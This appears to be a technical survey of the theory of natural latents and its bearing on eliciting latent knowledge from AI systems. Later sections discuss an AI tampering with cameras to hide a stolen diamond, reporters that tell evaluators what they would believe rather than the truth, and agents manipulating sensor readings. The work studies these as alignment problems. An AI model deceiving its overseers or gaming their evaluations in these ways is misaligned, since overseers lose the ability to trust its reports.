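Their example from physics is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can learn the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed states of two well-separated chunks are nearly independent.

### Why Bob's latent must contain Alice's

The main step is to show that a mediating latent determines every redundant one. Let Λ mediate between X₁ and X₂, and let R be redundant, so that R = f(X₁) = g(X₂) for some functions f and g. If we fix a value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ become independent, and so do f(X₁) and g(X₂). Two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. If each took some value with probability p, the first would take it and the second would not with probability p(1 − p), which is zero only if p is 0 or 1. R therefore has only one possible value for each value of Λ, so it is a function of Λ.

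If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and Bob's latent mediates by assumption, so Bob's latent determines Alice's. This holds even if his model doesn't mention her latent. His model includes X₁ and X₂, and his forecasts match hers, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) are always equal in his model too.

The proof also gives a translation method. Suppose Bob's latent is an unlabelled code and its current value is 17. Alice can have his model generate a plant's height from that value and then apply her own rule to the height. If the height is 1.8 metres, 17 means a sunflower. Every other height the model could generate from 17 would lead to the same answer.

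Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee. Bob may use any latent that mediates, including X₁ itself, because once we know X₁, we can't learn anything more about it from X₂. If he uses X₁, Alice's latent is a function of his only if X₁ determines it. The same holds for X₂, so a guarantee that covers every latent Bob might use requires X₁ and X₂ to each determine Alice's latent, which is the definition of redundancy. We also assume that Alice's latent mediates, since otherwise a constant would qualify without explaining anything.

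When both agents have natural latents, each agent's latent determines the other's. Without redundancy, translation can fail in both directions. In the two-state machine described earlier, the past and future are independent given either the hidden state or the count of zeros since the last 1, but neither variable determines the other. In the seed example, an unlimited batch of seeds reveals the product ab but not a or b, so only the product is sure to translate.

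*Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies the theorem to the case where Bob's model is a large neural network. Alice thinks that a list of numbers comes from rolls of a biased die, and the network makes about the same forecasts as she does. If a researcher can find activations in the network that mediate between the first 100 numbers and the next 100, those activations must approximately encode the die's bias, possibly along with much else.

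### The median of a thousand coin flips

Real latents rarely meet the conditions exactly, so the theorem has an approximate version with errors in bits. Let ε be the information that X₁ and X₂ still give about each other once we know Λ, and let H(R|X₁) be the average uncertainty about R that remains after seeing X₁. Then

H(R|Λ) ≤ ε + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂).

To see why, suppose we know Λ and then learn X₁. The remaining uncertainty about R is at most H(R|X₁). The uncertainty about R that X₁ removed cannot exceed the information X₁ gave about X₂ and R together. That information is at most ε about X₂, plus at most H(R|X₂), the uncertainty about R that remains once X₂ is known.

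Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with Carol, who considers all biases of a coin equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is 1 if most flips are heads and 0 if most are tails, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are the observables, and the coin's bias mediates between them exactly. The first batch determines its own median, and a computer calculation shows that the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that median.

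A rough check gives the same figure. A batch locates the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. This happens about 6 per cent of the time, and the median then has about one bit of uncertainty.

The paper's general formula counts the larger redundancy error twice and bounds the uncertainty about the median given the bias at about 0.12 bits. Counting the two errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, because one of them is zero. The true uncertainty is about 0.04 bits. Translation in the other direction fails because knowing that most flips were heads leaves the bias anywhere in the upper half of its range. The median therefore does not mediate and is not a natural latent.

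*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* cautions that low remaining entropy may not imply other senses of "approximately determined". Low entropy does imply that the best guess is usually right, because its probability of error is at most half the entropy in bits. For Carol's median, the remaining entropy is 0.058 bits, so the best guess is wrong less than 3 per cent of the time. But this rate is an average, and the errors could all fall in the cases that matter most.

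### A customer and a bartender

Wentworth and Lorell also have a version for Solomonoff inductors, which replaces probabilities with shortest descriptions. In their example, a customer in a foreign bar sees an unfamiliar drink on another table and asks for the same. The bartender checks by showing the customer a picture of it on the menu, the customer agrees, and the expected kind of drink arrives. Two examples are too few to teach a category from nothing, so the customer and the bartender must already have been sorting drinks in much the same way.

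Suppose both agents have a record of each drink as a string of bits. They look for a shared string Λ and a private string for each drink, such that their machine prints a drink's record when given Λ and that drink's private string. Mediation requires Λ and all the private strings together to be almost as short as possible. Redundancy requires that, for each drink alone, Λ and some private string together be almost as short as the shortest description of that drink.

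For example, suppose every record starts with the same 1,000 random bits, followed by 500 random bits of its own. If Λ is the shared bits, describing two records together takes 2,000 bits and describing either alone takes 1,500, so mediation and redundancy both hold. If Λ is empty, describing the two together takes 3,000 bits, so mediation fails. If Λ contains the shared bits and the first record's private bits, describing the two together still takes 2,000 bits, but describing the second alone takes 2,000 instead of 1,500, so redundancy fails.

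If Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant, then by the theorem a short program computes Λ′ from Λ, with length at most proportional to the two errors plus a logarithmic term. Because Λ′ is part of an almost shortest description of each drink, a short program can compute it from any one drink. Λ must contain whatever two drinks have in common, so it must contain Λ′. A learner could move bits freely between the model and the noise for the single random string described earlier, but a natural latent can contain only bits that the drinks share.

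If the customer and the bartender both find natural latents, short programs can translate between the two latents. The bartender can make a new drink from the common pattern and fresh noise, and it will also fit the customer's pattern. To handle several kinds of drink, both divide the drinks into groups so that each group has its own natural latent and different groups share no information. If such a grouping exists, it is approximately unique, because two drinks that share information must be in the same group.

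Real drinks of different kinds have a lot in common, such as being liquids in glasses. The two learners must therefore treat these shared facts as background knowledge and look only at what remains, and each must know what background knowledge the other has. They must also agree beforehand on what counts as one drink.

### The cost of different machines

Wentworth and Lorell assume that both inductors use the same Turing machine. They note that one can allow for different machines by adding to the two errors the length of a program that simulates one machine on the other, but they do not pursue this. The figures below are inferred from that remark and the invariance theorem.

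Suppose the customer measures description lengths on U and the bartender measures them on V. As before, U needs 500 bits to emulate V, and V needs 300 to emulate U. To run the bartender's descriptions on U, we put an emulator for V at the front of the shared string, which adds 500 bits however many drinks there are. The shortest description on U can be up to 300 bits shorter than the shortest on V. A description within ε bits of the shortest on V may therefore be up to ε + 800 bits longer than the shortest on U once the emulator is added. Both conditions loosen by this amount, and the limit on the length of the translating program rises accordingly.

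Printing a latent from scratch takes about as many bits as the latent has, so the theorem guarantees nothing for latents shorter than about 800 bits. For a latent of a million bits, it still implies that the two learners share nearly all of the content, unless its unspecified constant factor is very large. If emulators for ordinary programming languages take 10,000 to 100,000 bits, as guessed, a latent would have to be longer than that before the theorem guaranteed anything.

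Translation can fail at this limit. Suppose V has the drinks' 1,000-bit pattern built in, and the bartender can retrieve it with a single bit. On V, each drink takes about 501 bits, whether it is described alone or with others, so an empty latent meets both conditions to within a few bits. The customer's latent still has 1,000 bits. The bartender could compute the customer's latent from the empty one with a program of about one bit, but the customer would need a program of about 1,000 bits.

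### Exact natural latents are rare

For many pairs of observables there is no natural latent to translate. In the exact case, some function of X₁ must always equal some function of X₂, and the observables must be independent given the value of that function. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) shows how fragile this is. A fair bit is one observable and a copy of it is the other, but noise sometimes replaces the copy with a fresh coin flip:

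| Chance of replacement | Bits that both observables determine exactly | Information they share, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 1 per cent | 0 | 0.955 |
| 10 per cent | 0 | 0.714 |

With any noise, all four combinations of the two bits are possible, so a function of the first bit that always equals a function of the second must be constant.

An approximate natural latent can still exist despite this noise. If Alice uses the first bit as her latent, it mediates exactly, and at 1 per cent noise, knowing the second bit leaves only 0.045 bits of uncertainty about the first.

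Errors are harder to keep small for continuous quantities. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) studies two observables that follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. It measures redundancy error by how much information one observable adds about the latent once the other is known. If the latent mediates exactly and treats the observables alike, this error is at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) for each of them. This minimum approaches half a bit as the observables become nearly identical, but drops to zero when they are exactly the same. Allowing some mediation error can reduce the redundancy error, but for nearly identical observables, no latent can have all its errors below about 0.21 bits.

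Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias of a die to be an approximate natural latent over the first 500 and the second 500 rolls, since both batches give about the same estimate of the bias. But a second batch of the same size halves the variance of the estimate, however large the batches are. For a coin, this adds half a bit of information about the bias. For a six-sided die, which has five free probabilities, the same reasoning gives about 2.5 bits.

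The missing half bit concerns only the last digits of the bias, and a thousand flips reveal about 4.4 bits in total. An agent who rounds the bias coarsely can usually recover the rounded value from either batch, but the rounded value no longer explains all of the agreement between the batches. The *Introduction* to this series of results says that the real world is not even approximately normal in this sense, and that it is unclear how much the results imply about the general case.

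The looser measure of redundancy in these results allows a latent to contain its own random noise, which no other agent could recover. For years it was an open question whether a noisy natural latent implies a noise-free one with similar errors. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in 2025, but it had a flaw. Lorell's *Redux* (2026) proves the result for any two observables with finitely many values, and the proof has been verified in Lean, a proof-checking language.

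The noise-free latent's total error is at most 1,771 times that of the noisy one. Replies to the proof reduced this factor to 96 and showed that it cannot be below 1.948. With a factor of 96, the bound is useful if the noisy latent's total error is 0.001 bits, because the noise-free latent's error is then below 0.1 bits, but not if it is 0.05 bits, because the limit is then 4.8 bits.

### When forecasts only nearly agree

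The approximate theorem allows errors in mediation and redundancy, but it still requires the agents' forecasts to match exactly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives an example where they don't match. A channel receives a million random bits and outputs a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2^−50.

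Alice's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, and Bob's is empty. Each latent has errors of around a billionth of a bit under its own agent's forecasts. The KL divergence between the forecasts is only about 50 bits in either direction, which is tiny compared with the message's length, yet nobody could recover Alice's latent from Bob's.

One reader replied that evidence ought to work this way, since a short report of a decisive experiment can change how researchers model an entire brain. The agents are also far from agreeing in total variation. Alice is almost sure the output will match the input and Bob is almost sure it will not, so the distance between their forecasts is close to 1.

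If that distance is small, a version of the guarantee follows from the original proof. Suppose f(X₁) and g(X₂) are equal with probability 1 − δ under Alice's forecasts, and Bob's forecasts are within total variation distance d of hers. Then f(X₁) and g(X₂) are equal with probability at least 1 − δ − d under Bob's forecasts. They are independent given Bob's latent, so for each value of that latent, they match with probability no greater than that of the most likely value of f(X₁). If Bob guesses that value, he will compute Alice's latent correctly with probability at least 1 − δ − d.

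Bayesians whose opinions have merged can therefore still translate natural latents with few errors, but those rare errors may be large. If Alice thinks the million-bit output is always unrelated to the input, and Bob thinks it is a copy once in 10,000 times, the distance between their forecasts is only about 0.0001. But a latent that records the message whenever the output is a copy contains 100 bits on average, while Alice's latent is empty.

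Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their theorem is not robust when forecasts agree only approximately. They say the version for shortest descriptions does not have this problem. It compares descriptions of the same data, so it does not depend on two predictive distributions.

### Dividing the data in the same way

Alice and Bob must also agree on what the two observables are. Suppose a record has four bits, two coin flips followed by a repeat of both, as in 0, 1, 0, 1. Alice divides it into the first half and the second half, so her natural latent is the pair of flips. Bob divides it into the odd-numbered bits and the even-numbered bits, which are independent, so a constant mediates between them. The agents make identical forecasts for the whole record, and each has an exact natural latent, but nobody can compute Alice's from Bob's.

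Adragna raises the related objection that a data set can have far too many natural latents. A collection of dogs may have one, and so may any subset, such as the grey dogs with three legs. The theorem does not predict which of these an AI system would learn. *An ontology of representations limits of universality* argues that the pressures towards shared concepts depend on the observer and the scale of observation, and that current AI systems converge on the human-scale world as human instruments and theories present it. If so, an agent with very different sensors might not share the division that the theorem needs.

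In Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, a model can have a separate latent for each group of observables, so it doesn't need to settle on a single latent (*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, 2026). For points that fall into clusters, one latent might be the centre of a cluster and another the centre of a group of clusters. In a perfect condensation, each observable determines every latent that contributes to it.

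If two agents both have perfect condensations, we can choose any group of observables and collect all the latents in each model that contribute to every observable in the group. Each agent's collection then determines the other's. The natural latent result is the special case with one latent that contributes to every observable. Condensation makes translation possible for models with many latents, but the agents still need the same list of observables.

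### Translations that fail under intervention

A natural latent depends on the circumstances in which the agents observe the data. In the field of flowers, Alice might identify tulips by their height and Bob by their colour, and their categories would match. If someone paints a tulip yellow, Alice still calls it a tulip, but Bob calls it a sunflower. The translation was correct for every plant they had seen, but it does not determine how either agent will classify the painted one.

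Agents can also share a natural latent and disagree about its cause. Suppose the coin learner and the urn learner from earlier divide an endless series of results into odd-numbered and even-numbered ones. Each half reveals the long-run frequency of successes, and the results are independent given that frequency, so the frequency is an exact natural latent for both learners. The coin learner calls this frequency the coin's bias, and the urn learner calls it the long-run share of red balls. Each can translate the other's term perfectly, but they disagree about what would happen after 100 forced failures.

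Finally, the guarantee covers only what the observables determine. One reader replied to Wentworth and Lorell that people often care about things that typical sensors come nowhere near determining. Such things cannot be redundant over the sensor readings, so Alice has no guarantee that Bob's latent contains them, even if his forecasts of every reading match hers.

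## An AI system questioned about what its trainers cannot observe

People may want to ask an AI system about something that their sensors don't reveal. If the system and its trainers agree on every sensor reading, those readings can't show whether its answers are right. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to train a system to report what its own model implies about such things. This problem, known as ELK, is hard because a system that gives whatever answer its trainers would reach looks as good, wherever they can check, as one that reports what its own model implies.

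### The guarded diamond

In one example, an AI system operates a building that protects a diamond. Part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose forecast footage looks good to people. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look just as good.

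To forecast the footage correctly in such a case, the predictor must represent the tampering somehow. The trainers therefore add a reporter, a second output that can use the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to tell what happened.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator computes the trainers' variables from the predictor's. If the predictor's model has a variable for what occupies each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the room. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person would conclude.

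| What happens | Footage | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief clumsily covers the camera with a photograph and takes the diamond | An obvious photograph | No | No |
| A thief tampers undetectably and takes the diamond | The diamond | No | Yes |

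People can label only the first three cases correctly, and on those the two reporters have the same training error. If people sometimes make predictable labeling mistakes, the human simulator has the lower training error because it reproduces them.

### Labels from better-informed people

The trainers could try to include cases that would fool an ordinary observer. For instance, one person could operate the building, deceive the people watching, and then record what really happened. A reporter that imitates the watchers would get these cases wrong.

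But training could also produce a reporter that imitates a more thorough watcher. Suppose people could find a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, and the operator exploits one of them. A watcher who thinks of only three others will miss it, but a simulated watcher who checks all hundred will find it. This reporter answers correctly throughout training, yet it fails if the system later exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows.

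AI assistants could teach people more about transistors, but Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs little more computing power than training the predictor. Within that limit, training might produce a predictor whose model goes beyond anything the assistants could explain. People could also try to adopt whichever model forecasts best, but that model might have no variable for diamonds, in which case they could use it to label only the footage.

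These arguments concern the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one plausible system for which it fails, so their counterexamples don't show how often the method would fail. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center, which produced the original report, offered up to $50,000 for new ideas. It suspected that better data would not be enough, and that training would also have to depend on the model's internal structure.

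### Honest answers and capable agents

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem with causal graphs that include an agent's decision and its payoff. Its example is an AI weather reporter that receives temperature, rainfall and wind measurements and answers questions about the weather.

They call a variable observable for a party that has direct access to its value when making a decision, and latent for that party otherwise. If the agent and its developers both see only the three measurements, sunshine is latent for both, though the agent may be better at inferring it. For training, the variables that matter are those latent for the developers, because the developers' feedback can't depend directly on them.

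An answer is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value. It is honest if it gives the value that is most probable under the agent's own causal model, given what the agent observes. A football referee who relies on assistants with 99 per cent accuracy will sometimes repeat a wrong call, which is honest but not truthful.

An agent is robustly capable if it makes the best possible decisions under every change to the environment's probabilities, including interventions. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows no wind. If the payoff depends on the real wind, a robustly capable weather reporter that has information about the fault will ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

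As the section on causal graphs explained, Richens and Everitt proved that such an agent's causal model must be close to the true one in almost all environments of a certain kind. Friedl and colleagues apply this result to questions whose answers follow with certainty from what the agent observes. The true model gives the right answer a probability of 1, so a capable enough agent's model gives it a probability of more than 1/2. The agent's best guess is then always right, so an answer is honest exactly when it is true. Developers who can recognise true answers can therefore encourage honesty by rewarding them.

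### The impossibility theorem

When developers can't observe the truth, they have to base the reward on an evaluator's best guess. If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent becomes an evaluation simulator, meaning it gives the answer the evaluator would give.

For example, suppose the evaluator assumes that every warm day is sunny. If the agent's model gives clouds a probability of 0.9 on a warm day, the agent still earns the reward only by answering "sunny". Unpredictable mistakes need not have this effect. If the evaluator sees the true weather but misjudges it at random one time in ten, the answer "cloudy" earns the reward with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the honest answer is still the most likely to be rewarded.

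The impossibility theorem assumes an evaluator that makes no mistakes during training but would make some under other conditions. It also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning it may produce any agent that performs as well as possible in training. Such a strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares two payoffs, one for giving the true answer and one for matching the evaluator. The evaluator is always right in training, so the same decisions are optimal for both payoffs there. An agent that makes the best decisions for the second payoff under all conditions will perform perfectly in training, so an indifferent strategy may produce it. If every warm day in the training data was sunny, this agent will still answer "sunny" on warm, cloudy days in a new country.

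A better model of the weather would not make this agent honest, because its causal model may already be completely accurate. Richens and Everitt's theorem cannot show which payoff the agent has, because it assumes the payoff is known, and here two payoffs fit the same training behaviour. People may also be uncertain about the agent's causal model if they see only a limited range of its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) constructs two causal models that fit the same observed behaviour but imply different decisions after an intervention.

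Friedl and colleagues summarise their result as showing that no strategy relying only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. The formal theorem is narrower because it requires indifference. It would not apply to a training algorithm that receives feedback only on behaviour but still favours honest agents, for instance because their programs are shorter. The proof also relies heavily on indifference, because under that assumption it needs only one dishonest agent that performs perfectly.

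Real training probably favours some networks over others that predict equally well. For example, transformers tend to represent belief states linearly, although accurate prediction does not require this. But training could favour evaluation simulators as easily as honest agents.

### Favouring the direct translator

Christiano and colleagues consider several penalties meant to make training favour the direct translator, including one on complexity. The human simulator needs a model of human reasoning, while the direct translator only has to define some human concepts in the predictor's terms. If the simulator took a million bits and the translator 100,000, a learner that prefers short programs would choose the translator. Switching to a different machine could not reverse that choice if the emulators between the two machines took 300 and 500 bits.

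However, the translator's length depends on the predictor. If the predictor's model describes the room as physical fields instead of solid objects, defining "diamond" might take two million bits. The same preference for short programs would then select the human simulator.

Another penalty applies to reporters that rely on late stages of the predictor's computation. The direct translator can answer once the predictor has located the diamond, whereas the human simulator seems to need the finished footage. But if a thief first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever, and only then decides whether to steal it, what people will believe is settled before what happens to the diamond. A dishonest reporter could then answer before an honest one.

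The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes looking for a change in the reason behind a forecast. Researchers would use cases without tampering to find the normal reason why the predicted footage shows the diamond, then test whether the same reason accounts for the footage in a new case. This would avoid translating the whole model into human terms, but it requires a usable account of the normal reason. That may be hard to obtain, since there were 85 working circuits even in the small network that computed exclusive or.

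In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to influence how a model generalises without examining its internals. They label each training example with a description of the evaluator, then ask the model for answers that would satisfy a better evaluator. In one experiment, a language model judged users' answers to one-digit additions. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. When the researchers specified an evaluator with no suggestibility, average accuracy was 73.8 per cent, compared with 51.5 per cent for models trained without labels.

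Three of the nine labelled training runs failed to overcome the model's original tendency to agree with users. The training also included evaluators that already gave more reward for rejecting wrong answers than for accepting them. The experiment therefore shows that labels can help a model generalise to a somewhat stricter evaluator, but not that they would produce honest answers to questions that no evaluator can check.

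### Goals written in an old model's terms

A similar problem arises when an agent's goal, rather than a question, refers to latent variables. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model without clearly defined atoms, its goal no longer has a definite meaning.

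Programmers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which don't depend on the model. But de Blanc objects that people care about the world outside the sensors, and that an agent might manipulate its readings, as in the diamond example.

The proposed alternative maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The value of a new state is the average value of the old states it maps to. A second map goes from the old model to the new. To test the pair, we translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate that prediction back. The translated prediction should match the new model's prediction, and the same should hold in the other direction. The maps should also preserve forecasts of sensor readings. De Blanc looks for the maps that minimize the sum of the KL divergences for all these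 comparisons.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The last column below applies the same map to a different goal, standing in the old third cell:

| Cell in the new model | Matching cells in the old model | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the old third cell |
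|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Second | 0 | 0 |
| Third | Second or third, about equally likely | 0 | 0.50 |
| Fourth | Third | 0 | 1 |
| Fifth | Fourth | 1 | 0 |

The original goal translates as expected, because the agent can see when it is at the right end. With the other goal, the sensors don't distinguish the states, so much of the translation depends on the method. The method gives the new fourth cell full value and the middle cell half, though nothing in the original goal determines these values.

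De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and the same sensors and actions, and it takes too much computation for large models. Even in the corridor, the search found several local optima, and the map above is the best result of ten runs.

The method also ignores the names of states, so it can't always distinguish a goal from its opposite. Suppose a diamond is in one of two sealed boxes, and no sensor reading or action depends on which one. Swapping the boxes changes none of the predictions the method compares, so it can't determine which box the original goal referred to.

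### Shared structure that would help

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers use the same variables and that each question clearly refers to one of those variables. Their theorem therefore shows that a shared vocabulary is not enough for honesty. Without a shared vocabulary, it may even be unclear what an honest answer would be.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) makes a stronger assumption about how a system's variables relate to human concepts. It assumes that people rate a system's behaviour by adding up the values of the features they believe it has. Suppose valid code earns 2 points and a security flaw subtracts 5. An evaluator who misses a flaw in valid code gives it 2 points. A learner can't infer from this rating alone that flaws are bad, let alone how bad. If the evaluator notices a flaw in another valid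 program and gives it −3 points, the learner can infer the 5-point penalty from the difference between the ratings, provided that it knows which flaw the evaluator noticed.

Lang and Forré prove that the learner can do without an exact list of the evaluator's features if it has a richer set of features and a linear map from them to the evaluator's. The map must work both for what the system did and for what the evaluator believes it did, and the ratings must cover enough cases to determine the values. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal features of large AI models might meet these conditions, but their work is theoretical and they do not test this.

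If the diamond's presence were a natural latent over the footage from two cameras, Wentworth and Lorell's theorem would guarantee a translation. But when a thief hides the diamond's absence from both cameras, the theorem does not guarantee one, and these are the cases that matter most.

Agreement between networks about which inputs are similar is some evidence that they share concepts. Researchers have also looked for a direction in a language model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecks probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023. In two language models, probes trained on statements about cities correctly classified 96 and 99 per cent of negated statements about Spanish translations. A classifier given only the wording did no better than chance, so the probes had detected more than patterns of words.

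*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) finds that truth directions work reliably mainly for recalled facts. In one model with 32 layers, a probe trained on simple statements about cities was almost perfect from the fourth layer. But it misclassified nearly all negated statements from the fourth layer to the tenth, and classified them well only in the middle layers. For arithmetic and for counting cities in longer lists, a truth direction appeared later, and probes trained on simple facts transferred less well as the tasks required more steps. Instructing the model to judge correctness also changed the direction.

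*Two challenges for ELK* also raises the difficulty of telling a system's beliefs apart from its other representations. A direction that tracks what people would accept as true could pass the tests on cities and translations, because people know those answers. To distinguish it from a direction that tracks the system's own beliefs, researchers would need statements on which the two differ and an independent way to find out what the system's model implies.
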